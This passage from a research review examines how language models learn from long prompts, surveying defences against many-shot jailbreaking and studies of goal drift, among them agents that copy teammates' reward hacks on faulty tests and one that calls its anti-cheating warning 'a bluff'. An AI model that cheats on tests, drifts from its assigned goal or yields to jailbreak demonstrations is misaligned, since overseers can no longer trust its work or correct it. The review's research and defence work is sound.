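where yᵢ is a vector that represents answer i and rᵢ is its score. High-scoring answers pull harder. With a simple enough output layer, and scores measured from their average, this matches a step of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same:

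KL divergence ≤ ½·Λ·(η · r_max · y_max)²

Here r_max is the size of the largest score, y_max is the length of the longest answer vector, and Λ measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the activation. The limit does not depend on N, so it is the same for a thousand examples as for ten. A cap like this could prevent a crossover instead of delaying it.

The bound might still be too loose to help. If Λ and r_max are 1, η is 0.5 and y_max is 2, the bound is 0.5, which would let the probability of a harmful answer rise from 1% to about 22%.

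The bound also depends on strong assumptions: a simplified output layer, linear attention with hand-picked weights, and limits on the scores and vectors. The construction divides by N, and if the layer summed the examples instead, the bound would grow with N². The bound covers only a single update, so the total shift over many rounds could be much larger. Kaneko and Baldwin do not claim that trained models use the hand-picked weights.

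Real models did show signs of similar behaviour. In five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, answers with higher scores in the prompt gained more probability, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.74. Shuffling the scores removed the effect. Two of the four tasks scored answers by how well they defeated a model's safety training, and the correlation held there too. The changes in probability also resembled those from one real REINFORCE step, with a cosine similarity above 0.45, where 1 means the same direction.

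As the number of scored answers (N) rose from 2 to 32, the change in each answer's log-probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N. This is consistent with averaging over answers that push the model in different directions, since each answer's share of the average falls as N grows. The demonstrations in a many-shot attack all push the model in the same direction, so averaging would keep their combined effect constant as more are added, but the measured effect grows. The bound may therefore describe how models use scored answers without limiting jailbreaking.

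### Prediction errors inside the model

Another approach looks for the signal that a learning rate would multiply. In reinforcement learning, an agent often keeps an estimate of how good each action is and corrects it after every result:

error = reward + d·(best value available next) − expected value

new value = expected value + η·error

Here d discounts future rewards. If the outcome is as good as expected, the error is zero and the estimates don't change. Since η multiplies the error, halving the error would have the same effect on them as halving the learning rate.

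Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this error in Llama 3 70B. The model played 30 rounds of a simple text game, each with two left-or-right choices followed by a reward. It often found the best strategy. An agent using the formula above matched the model's choices better than one that ignored future rewards or one that repeated past actions.

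To search the activations, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express each activation as a combination of a few features. One feature in layer 34 of 80 correlated at 0.58 with the error computed by the formula. This feature jumped when the game's rules changed without warning, as a prediction error should.

Changing the signal changed how Llama learned. When Demircan and colleagues set this one feature to zero before each choice, Llama did significantly worse and its choices looked less like those of the learning agent. Switching off the least related feature in the same layer did not have this effect on its choices. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of other agents learning to cross a grid. Switching off four error features made its predictions much worse, while switching off unrelated ones had little effect.

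In a third task, which had no rewards, the model read a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. Switching off one error feature reduced its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Each step had about four possible next points, so 24.3% was close to the best possible accuracy.

These experiments are the best evidence that a language model has an internal signal that its in-context learning depends on, but they don't show that adjusting the signal by degrees would adjust the speed of learning. Demircan and colleagues set features to zero or to a fixed negative value, but did not test whether weakening one by half slowed learning by half. A lower final score can also mean that the model plays worse, not that it learns more slowly. In the network task, the error signal recovered quickly in later layers, so a single feature may not control it for long.

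The features came from one model, and each task had its own autoencoders. A many-shot attack has no rewards, but the random walk had none either. It is not yet known whether the same signal responds to an unexpected answer from an assistant.

### Learning rates fitted to choices

One can also estimate a learning rate from behaviour alone. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, choose between pairs of slot machines described in text. They fitted the formula

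new value = old value + η·(reward − old value)

with one learning rate for results better than expected and another for worse ones. The rates were 0.87 for good news and 0.10 for bad. If the model expects 25 cents from a machine, a win of 50 cents raises its estimate to about 47 cents, while a win of nothing lowers it only to 22.5.

The pattern depended on how the prompt described the events. When the prompt also reported what the other machine would have paid, the model learned more from bad news about that machine than from good news. In both cases it gave more weight to results that confirmed its choice. When the prompt attributed a play to "someone else", the difference between good and bad news disappeared. In that experiment, the learning rates for the model's own choices were 0.35 and 0.08, so even the rate for good news varied widely across tasks.

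A single in-context learning rate therefore seems unlikely, at least in this model. Each rate applies to one kind of event described in one way. Similarly, the effect of new coin flips in Li and colleagues' experiments depended on how the record was laid out.

The same result suggests that the wording around a piece of evidence can change how much a model learns from it. Rewording would be an easy learning intervention, since it needs no access to the model's activations. But Schubert and colleagues warn that the fitted rates may not be causally linked to how the model works, because some other process could produce the same choices. Small transformers that they trained only on slot-machine tasks developed the same asymmetry, so it may simply be a good strategy for such games. Nobody has shown that relabelling harmful demonstrations as someone else's dialogue would make a model learn less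 from them.

### Write strength in models with a running memory

Some newer models contain an explicit learning rate. In certain layers, they replace standard attention, which accesses every earlier token, with a fixed-size memory that they update as they process the text. This memory is a matrix S that links keys to values. The layer retrieves a stored value by multiplying S by its key.

In DeltaNet, one such design, each token supplies a key k, a new value v and a write strength β between 0 and 1. The update is

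new S = S − β·(S·k − v)·kᵀ

S·k is the value the memory gives for that key, so S·k − v is a prediction error. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) calls β a "writing strength" and a learning rate. When β is 0, the memory stays the same, and when it is 1, the new value v replaces the old one. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) shows that the update is exactly one step of gradient descent on ½‖S·k − v‖², with β as the step size.

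Suppose the memory returns 2 for a key of length one, a new token supplies 10 for the same key, and β is 0.25. The error is −8, so the stored value rises by 2 to 4. A second identical token raises it to 5.5. With β at 0.125, the values would be 3 and then about 3.9.

Yang and colleagues' own design, Gated DeltaNet, first multiplies the whole memory by a number between 0 and 1, so that old contents fade. If that number is 0.9, the stored 2 fades to 1.8 before the first write raises it to 3.85. The fading determines how long a demonstration lasts, while β determines how strongly it changes the memory.

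β does not cancel out, unlike the learning rate in Dherin and colleagues' equivalence. The model computes β for each token, and someone with access to the model can override it. The next table shows how far repeated writes of the same value move one memory entry from its old value towards the new one, under four invented settings. Here t is the number of the write.

| Writes | β = 0.25 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25/t | β = 0.25/t² |
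|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 68% | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| 16 | 99% | 88% | 59% | 35% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 71% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 36% |

Halving β only delays the change, just as halving γ only delays a crossover. If β falls in proportion to 1/t, the change takes far longer but is still completed after enough writes. Only a steeper fall, such as 1/t², keeps the old value from disappearing. However, a model with such a schedule would also learn almost nothing new late in a long prompt, including from the user's latest instructions. The table also covers only one entry in one layer, whereas real demonstrations write to many.

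Changing the write strength affects in-context learning in practice. Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, trained small models to classify rows of a table from labelled rows in the prompt. DeltaNet did well at first, but deteriorated once the prompt was more than two to four times as long as the 1,000-row tables used in training. The model had learned write strengths that suited its training length but were too large later in longer prompts. Its memory was large enough, since Schnurr and colleagues optimised the contents directly and found a state that made good use of 128,000 rows.

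They therefore made β decay, multiplying it at row t by 256/(t + 256). This halves β at row 256 and cuts it to about 2.5% of its usual value at row 10,000. DeltaNet then kept improving beyond its training length, with only a minor decline on very long tables. Accuracy on a benchmark of real tables rose from 83.9% to 84.4%.

A lower learning rate can evidently improve useful learning from a long prompt, but it might also help a model learn from harmful demonstrations, because smaller steps let the model average over more of them. This schedule eventually falls like 1/t, so it sets no cap either.

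The closest existing work to a safety application is *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), which targets both sycophancy and the opposite fault of ignoring good evidence. While the model reads the prompt, the method multiplies β by a factor below 1 for text that puts pressure on the model, and moves β closer to 1 for text that carries evidence. This is a learning intervention in the strict sense, because the memory carries the effect into the reply.

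Using the method against harmful demonstrations would require deciding which tokens to weaken, a problem that also limits turning down attention. The method would also miss any layer that still uses standard attention, so demonstrations could still influence a mixed model like Qwen3.8-27B. And β may not remain a single number. *KDA+* (2026) describes a successor to Gated DeltaNet with separate gates for erasing and writing, each with its own value for every channel of the memory. No one seems to have published a test of limiting write strength against many-shot jailbreaking.

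## Defences tested against many-shot jailbreaking

Researchers have tested few of the learning interventions described so far against many-shot jailbreaking. Most of the defences they have tested against it change the text the model reads or train the model further. They have tested steering vectors mostly against other kinds of jailbreak.

### Refusals before the attack

Examples of refusal might teach a model to refuse, just as harmful examples can teach it to comply. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), who are not the group that swapped the sentiment labels, tested this idea in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Their in-context defence puts one or two examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request before everything the user sends. It needs no access to the model's weights or activations.

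The defence did well against some jailbreaks that contain no demonstrations. For example, two refusals cut the success of an attack that adds a computer-generated string of characters from 60% to 4% on Vicuna-7B. Harmful demonstrations were harder to stop. These are the attack success rates on the same model:

| Refusals in the prompt | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 harmful demonstrations | 10 harmful demonstrations |
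|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

With two refusals, Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell slightly from 6.68 to 6.59, and replies took only 2% longer.

On the log-odds scale, two refusals lowered the attack's success by 2.2 against one harmful demonstration, 0.4 against five and 1.7 against ten. A pure shift of the prior would lower it by the same amount each time. These figures are rough because they are converted from success rates over many requests, not from the probability of success on a single request. Still, there is no sign that the defence gets stronger as the number of harmful demonstrations increases.

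Wei and colleagues also proved a result about how many examples each side needs. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful writer, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. Each example separates the two by at least Δ in log-probability. The model then comes within ε of the harmful writer's behaviour once the number of harmful demonstrations k satisfies

k ≥ (1/Δ)·(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

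For refusals, 1 − λ replaces λ. If λ is 1%, ε is 5% and Δ is 1, nine harmful demonstrations are enough to make the model almost fully harmful, and four refusals to make it almost fully safe. It takes fewer refusals because a well-trained model already favours safe behaviour. But the proof only covers prompts that contain one kind of example. If a prompt contains both kinds and they count equally, each refusal cancels one harmful demonstration, so the defender needs about as many refusals as the attacker has harmful demonstrations, and the attacker can supply hundreds.

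That is roughly what Anil and colleagues found when they tested the defence against 205 demonstrations. On requests about deception, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Warnings in ordinary language, placed both before and after the prompt, lowered it to 2%, though Anil and colleagues left for later work whether these warnings worsen responses to harmless prompts.

### One refusal after the request

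Wei and colleagues suggested putting the refusals after the conversation instead, but did not test this. Chen and colleagues tested the idea with a method called SafeEnd, which adds one exchange after the user's request. In it, someone asks how to get past security checks and the assistant declines. The same exchange follows every prompt, harmful or not.

They compared SafeEnd with several other defences against 32 harmful demonstrations. Two of these, MTSA and MUSE, fine-tune the model on conversations in which someone tries to break its safety training. The first two result columns show attack success rates on HarmBench requests. The last shows Llama's average score on seven tests of ordinary ability.

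| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary ability (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 39.5% | 33.9 |
| Filter for improbable text | 56.5% | 35.5% | 33.5 |
| Ten refusals (in-context defence) | 55.0% | 34.0% | 33.2 |
| Ranking five candidate replies | 52.0% | 31.5% | 32.8 |
| MTSA | 28.0% | 16.5% | 31.3 |
| MUSE | 25.0% | 14.5% | 32.1 |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 3.5% | 33.6 |

SafeEnd also lowered the rate from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It caused few extra refusals of harmless questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, Llama refused 9.0% without a defence, 9.2% with SafeEnd and 28.0% after MUSE. On another set, Qwen's refusals rose from 1.6% to 3.2%.

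The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table, because Chen and colleagues give the same undefended rates for longer attacks (64 demonstrations for Llama and 256 for Qwen). Qwen's true undefended rate at 32 demonstrations may be 22.0%. SafeEnd would still be well ahead, since only about 4% of attacks succeeded against it on either model.

With SafeEnd, the attack's success rate stayed low as the number of demonstrations grew to 256, never exceeding 4.2% for Llama or 3.5% for Qwen. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the defence does not weaken in longer contexts, but a fixed shift of the prior could produce the same result. Without a defence, Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% at 32 demonstrations to 39.5% at 256, an increase of only 0.8 in log-odds. A constant shift that left the rate at 3.5% with 256 demonstrations would leave it at about 1.5% with 32, and neither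 figure exceeds the reported maximum. Testing whether SafeEnd changes how the model learns from the demonstrations would require a model whose undefended rate rises much more.

By the definitions used here, SafeEnd is behaviour steering done with text. It adds the same push towards refusal to every prompt, even one with no demonstrations.

### Why the position matters

Chen and colleagues also varied the position of the refusal. Without a defence, the same attack on Llama succeeded 63.5% of the time. One refusal at the start of the context lowered the success rate to 58.0%, one in the middle lowered it to 42.5%, and one at the end lowered it to 4.2%. Adding more refusals early on hardly helps, since the ten used for in-context defence only lowered the rate to 55.0%.

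Their explanation extends the idea that harmful demonstrations act like harmful fine-tuning. The demonstrations push the activation at the request towards the harmless side, and the refusal pushes it back:

change at the request ≈ change from the demonstrations + change from the refusal

This cannot be right as written. Attention gives no weight to later positions, so the activations at the request are identical with and without SafeEnd. The refusal can only affect tokens that come after the request, including the ones from which the model begins its reply. It could change the request's activations only if it came before the request, and it had little effect in those positions.

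The order creates another problem for the formula, because a sum is the same in any order. Chen and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful demonstrations because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the activations, which gives a refusal an unusually large gradient. If that is true, a refusal at the start of the context should help too.

A simpler account is that the latest turn has the most influence on the reply. This fits the effect of position and the success of Anil and colleagues' warnings, which appeared at the end of the prompt but contained no demonstration of refusal. But if the model simply repeated the assistant's last action, it would also refuse harmless questions, and SafeEnd hardly changed its responses to those. More likely, the refusal just before the reply cues the model to refuse harmful requests, but the reply still depends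 on what the user asked.

It is not entirely clear what the model is replying to under SafeEnd. The defence cut the success rate of two attacks that escalate over several turns to 0.0% in all sixteen comparisons, from as high as 100%, but a model that had lost track of the conversation would also score zero. The results on ordinary tasks count against this explanation, since a model that ignored the question before the refusal could not do maths problems almost as well as before. It would help to test a neutral exchange of the same length at the end of the prompt, and a refusal followed by a stretch of neutral text. Chen and colleagues report neither control, and they leave attackers who adapt to the defence to future work.

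### Removing role markers

Chat models use special tokens to mark which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. An invented dialogue influences the model more if it contains these tokens. A company that hosts a model can strip them from user input, so an attacker has to use made-up labels that the model never saw in training. Stripping the tokens is a learning intervention, because it weakens the effect of demonstrations and does nothing to a prompt that has none.

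*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) tested cleaning, fine-tuning and the two together on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The fine-tuning used about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks of 8 to 65 demonstrations that ended with the assistant refusing or answering politely, and half of these attacks used made-up labels. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included so that the model could still learn from a prompt.

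They then tested the model on three sets of harmful requests and on a set of innocent questions with insulting answers. The first harmful set and the insults came from the same sources as the training attacks, while the other two were new. Most attacks had 48 demonstrations, though those in the third harmful set had 28. The table gives the share of inappropriate replies, averaged over two AI judges:

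| Test set | No defence | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests 2 (new) | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests 3 (new) | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Cleaning alone stopped nearly all the harmful replies but far fewer of the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that cleaning works partly because a small model cannot make sense of unfamiliar labels. A more capable model might understand them, so cleaning may work less well on such a model.

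### A flatter slope

Judges' verdicts at one length cannot show whether a defence only makes the attack need more demonstrations to succeed, so Ackerman and Panickssery also fitted the power law's intercept and slope, using the logarithm of −ln P averaged over the tokens of an inappropriate reply. The slope is the change in this logarithm for each doubling of the number of demonstrations, and a negative slope means that more demonstrations make the reply more likely.

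| Test set | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests 2 (new) | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful requests 3 (new) | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Cleaning made the slope significantly flatter for the harmful requests but left it at −0.013 for the insults, the same as with no defence. Cleaning cannot change the model's true starting point, because a prompt without demonstrations contains nothing to clean. Fine-tuning brought the slope to zero or slightly above in three of the four sets. Adding fine-tuning to cleaning raised the intercept from 0.05 to 0.10 on the first harmful set and from 0.18 to 0.21 on the second, and hardly changed it on the other two.

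So this fine-tuning mainly changed the slope, whereas Anil and colleagues' training changed the intercept and left the slope alone. A slope of zero is easier to interpret than one that is merely flatter, because it means further demonstrations do not make the inappropriate reply more likely, whatever the prior.

In the sets with slightly positive slopes, adding harmful demonstrations made the harmful reply less likely, which suggests that the model has not just learned to ignore them. Perhaps it now treats a long run of such examples as a sign that it should refuse, which would mean that the fine-tuning partly trained it to detect these prompts.

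Ackerman and Panickssery believe their training worked because it included attacks with made-up labels. Without those, they say, the improvement did not carry over to data outside the training set. Another possible explanation is the length of the attacks. Anil and colleagues tested their model on longer attacks than it had trained on, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested theirs on attacks no longer than the longest it had trained on. A flat slope in those tests does not show that the slope would stay flat for longer attacks.

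The model may still be vulnerable on the first harmful set after fine-tuning. The slope for this set remained negative, even though the model had trained on data from the same source. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin to succeed on it at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this out of reach because they give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran the same model on prompts of 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could fit 256 demonstrations in a prompt.

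### Whether useful learning survived

Fine-tuning against bad examples could have damaged the model's ability to learn from good ones. To check, Ackerman and Panickssery showed the fine-tuned model strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "odds" and "evens", and then gave it a new string to convert. The prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to infer the task from up to 64 examples. It did essentially as well as the original model.

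This result is encouraging because Anil and colleagues had worried that harmful and harmless learning might share a mechanism. At least in this model, training could suppress harmful learning without losing the harmless kind. But the evidence comes from one simple task, and the training data included number puzzles meant to protect harmless learning. It is unknown whether the model still learns as well on harder tasks, such as a difficult translation task with a hundred examples.

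Other side effects were modest. After fine-tuning, the model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, and its MT-Bench score fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73. In long friendly conversations, however, the AI judges preferred the original model's replies. On one set of everyday questions, they chose the original 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model 20% to 23%. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied training conversations would fix this.

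A variant of the training flattened the slope even more. It also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's replies inside the attack, to teach it the difference between that assistant and itself. Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned this variant because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour, although they found no sign of this in their tests.

Neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested a harmful request after a long stretch of essays or nonsense. Kim and colleagues found that such prompts weakened some models' refusals. Cleaning would have nothing to remove from these prompts, and fine-tuning on fake dialogues might not help either. SafeEnd would at least put a refusal right before the reply.

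### Steering vectors against jailbreaks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) built steering vectors from jailbreaks. Each vector is the average change that one kind of jailbreak makes to a middle layer's activation at the end of a harmful request. Subtracting the vector at every token should undo the jailbreak's effect.

The steering test covered seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used only prompts that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate started at 100%. After steering, the rate averaged between 0% and 5% on six of the models and 14% on Llama 3.2 3B. A vector made from one kind of jailbreak also worked against others that looked nothing like it. Random vectors of the same length left the rate between 57% and 85%, so disrupting the model accounts for some of the effect but far from all of it.

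The defence lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 2.8 percentage points for the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 for the Llama models and 16 for Qwen1.5-14B. Ball and colleagues used one layer and one strength, and expect tuning these to reduce the loss.

They did not test many-shot prompts, and they warn that such attacks may work through a different process. The closest attack in their collection was a jailbreak with only a few examples. It was among the most effective on the undefended models, and the low averages after steering include it.

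Jailbreak vectors may help against longer attacks, because much of their effect comes from restoring the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. When Ball and colleagues removed that part from the vectors, the attack success rate after steering on Vicuna 13B rose from 2% to 48%. Many-shot attacks seem to weaken a similar signal, judging by the drift in activations that Chen and colleagues measured. But that drift was still growing at 16 demonstrations, while the vector's correction is fixed in size, so a strength that is enough for 16 demonstrations might be too weak for 256.

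Steering towards refusal has a mixed record even on ordinary jailbreaks. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which learns how to steer towards refusal, blocked between 94% and 100% of attacks in one series of tests, but none of the attacks it names is many-shot. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) took a direction from a safety-trained model and added it to the original model. In a small Gemma 4 model, this raised the refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from 7% to only about 34%. The effect was also partial in two other models, and no steering strength tested switched them cleanly to refusing.

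No published study seems to have compared a learning intervention with behaviour steering on the same many-shot curve. The closest is an appendix in which Ackerman and Panickssery report trying three steering vectors against the attack that they later stopped with fine-tuning. One vector represented whether the model recognises a text as its own, and the other two represented the difference between the user's and the assistant's turns. They aimed to make the model distinguish the invented assistant from itself.

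Across different layers, strengths and scaling methods, the vectors were either too weak to affect the jailbreak or so strong that they also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. Fine-tuning the model with the vectors in place, so that it could learn what they meant, did not reliably beat fine-tuning alone.

This counts against one use of steering vectors, though Ackerman and Panickssery give no numbers for these attempts. Their vectors targeted how the model identifies who wrote the text. A refusal vector would instead act on the reply, and nobody appears to have measured how well one works as the number of harmful demonstrations rises from, say, 0 to 256.

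### Recent frontier models

Little public evidence exists on many-shot attacks against the strongest current models. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) found that harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, though the same content in another form succeeded 58% of the time. The paper concludes that developers have hardened frontier models against plain harmful examples. That may well be true, but the plain format it tested comes from Wei and colleagues' attack, which used at most 20 demonstrations, so the result is little evidence of how the models would respond to hundreds of demonstrations.

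Broader tests suggest that these models resist most jailbreaks, but not all. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks on three Claude models and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The strongest attack, which searches through many versions of a prompt, succeeded on 8.8% of harmful requests for Fable 5.1, 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

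The study does not report a many-shot result, and no 2026 system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) seems to give a success rate for attacks with hundreds of demonstrations. Newer models may not resist these attacks better. When three models were tested on the same set of attacks, the newest, Fable 5.1, was the easiest to break, at 8.2% compared with 2.7% for Fable 5.

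## Goal drift learned from a long context

In-context goal drift can happen without an attacker, because an agent's prompt grows with every action it takes. After a few hours, the prompt is mostly a record of past actions, tool results and messages, and the agent may drift from its goal for more than one reason.

Suppose a fund tells an agent to buy only low-emission stocks, and after 50 rounds the agent starts buying oil companies. The instruction at the top of the prompt may have lost its influence. Researchers can test this by replacing the 50 rounds with neutral filler of the same length and seeing whether the agent still buys oil. The agent may instead be imitating purchases already in its record. If so, a record full of oil purchases should produce drift, while an equally long record of wind-farm purchases should not. Or the fund may have changed its goal, which makes buying oil correct.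 Researchers can test for this by changing the goal partway through and checking that the agent follows the new one, since continuing to buy wind farms would then be the error.

### A simulated fund manager

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) were the first to systematically measure goal drift in agents over long tasks. Each agent managed a fictional fund's portfolio, with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising emissions. Each step represented a financial quarter, in which the agent used its tools to look up stocks, then bought and sold. The fastest-growing stocks were always high emitters, so the agent could not serve both goals.

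The main drift score compares a test run with an undisturbed baseline run. If the share of its budget that the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal is 80% in the baseline and 60% in the test, it scores 0.2. A second score measures whether the agent fails to sell stocks that no longer fit its goal.

In one setting, the agents (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch to it. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, they scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

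That wording was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. The agent maximised profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then had to minimise emissions for ten steps. Drift generally increased with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs. Even after 64 steps, or over 90,000 tokens, its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old stocks.

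To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower on almost every measure, so distance from the instruction explains little of it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. They conclude that imitation matters more than distance, but call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not significant. The second test is also flawed because an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any other goal.

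There is better evidence that instructions fade in chat. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to always reply in French. Compliance fell significantly within eight rounds. In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped between turns but stayed nearly level while the model was writing. However, the copies also began to follow each other's instructions, which imitation would produce but fading alone would not.

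### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer models in the same trading simulation: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The agents' goal was profit, and they faced 30 steps of pressure towards lower emissions. Over ten runs each, the newer models showed essentially no drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

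The researchers then had each newer model continue a drifted GPT-4o mini run for ten steps. The system prompt still gave profit as the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, which had resisted the same pressure in their own runs, adopted the drift and generally made it worse. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 returned to it consistently. These results all come from a single drifted run, so another run might give a different ranking.

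Taking over after a goal switch was harder still. When GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on the temporary goal and ten more after the switch, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. In one ordinary goal-switching run, Qwen called two holdings "prime candidates for sale", then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. This looks more like a bias against undoing earlier decisions than a lost goal. Unclear instructions also contributed, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included existing investments.

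Drift also doesn't seem to come simply from giving the system prompt too little priority. In a separate test, a user message right after the system prompt told the model to pursue the opposite goal. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B came next. Yet Qwen was among the models most likely to drift when given a drifted record, so a model can reject a direct order to change its goal and still follow a long series of examples.

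The researchers also tested the third kind of change, where the agent *should* alter its plan. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen and Claude without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude did much better with reasoning. A defence that only made agents keep to their current plan would do badly on this test.

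Inherited drift was much weaker in a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room. The agents were instructed to put insured patients first, and reports of deaths and complaints pressured them to deviate. Only Qwen drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure. But "drift" here meant treating the sickest patients first, so a low score is not obviously a good result.

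### Copying a cheat or inferring permission

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid forbade any workaround and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

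Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, the share was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work. This change is faster than ordinary goal drift, but in both cases context overrides a standing instruction.

A single example had most of the effect. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record held no cheats, 86% when it held one accepted cheat and 94% when it held three. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17%, 58% and 68%. In log-odds, the first example added 4.1 for GPT-4.1 and 1.9 for Terra, and the next two together added 0.9 and 0.4. Under the belief formula, these figures imply a discount exponent of about 0.8 for both models, but three points per model are too few to test the formula. Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0 in Anil and colleagues' many-shot attacks, so the first cheat may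 work differently here, by showing the agent that cheating is allowed.

Vaid varied what the record said about the cheat. These results for GPT-5.6 Luna come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
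| A cheat with no label and no such sentence | 64% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, without the sentence | 81% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, with the sentence | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The agents seem to have cheated both because they inferred that it was permitted and because they learned from the example. The sentence about acceptance raised the log-odds of cheating by 2.5 with no example to copy, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. An unlabelled cheat raised them by 3.4 with no stated approval. The agents may have taken the lack of objection as approval, but this doesn't explain why a third of them cheated after a reviewer had rejected the cheat. The code probably matters too, because it shows a way to pass a test that honest work always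 fails.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes another case that supports the inference about permission. In a group of agents working on mathematical proofs, about 5% refused to cheat at first and then changed their minds. One reasoned that the warning in its prompt "now appears to be a bluff", because other agents had cheated without consequences.

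The agent's conclusion is wrong as long as the instructions still forbid the cheat, even though drawing it from new information resembles a justified change of plan. The mistake is avoidable, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Drift that levels off

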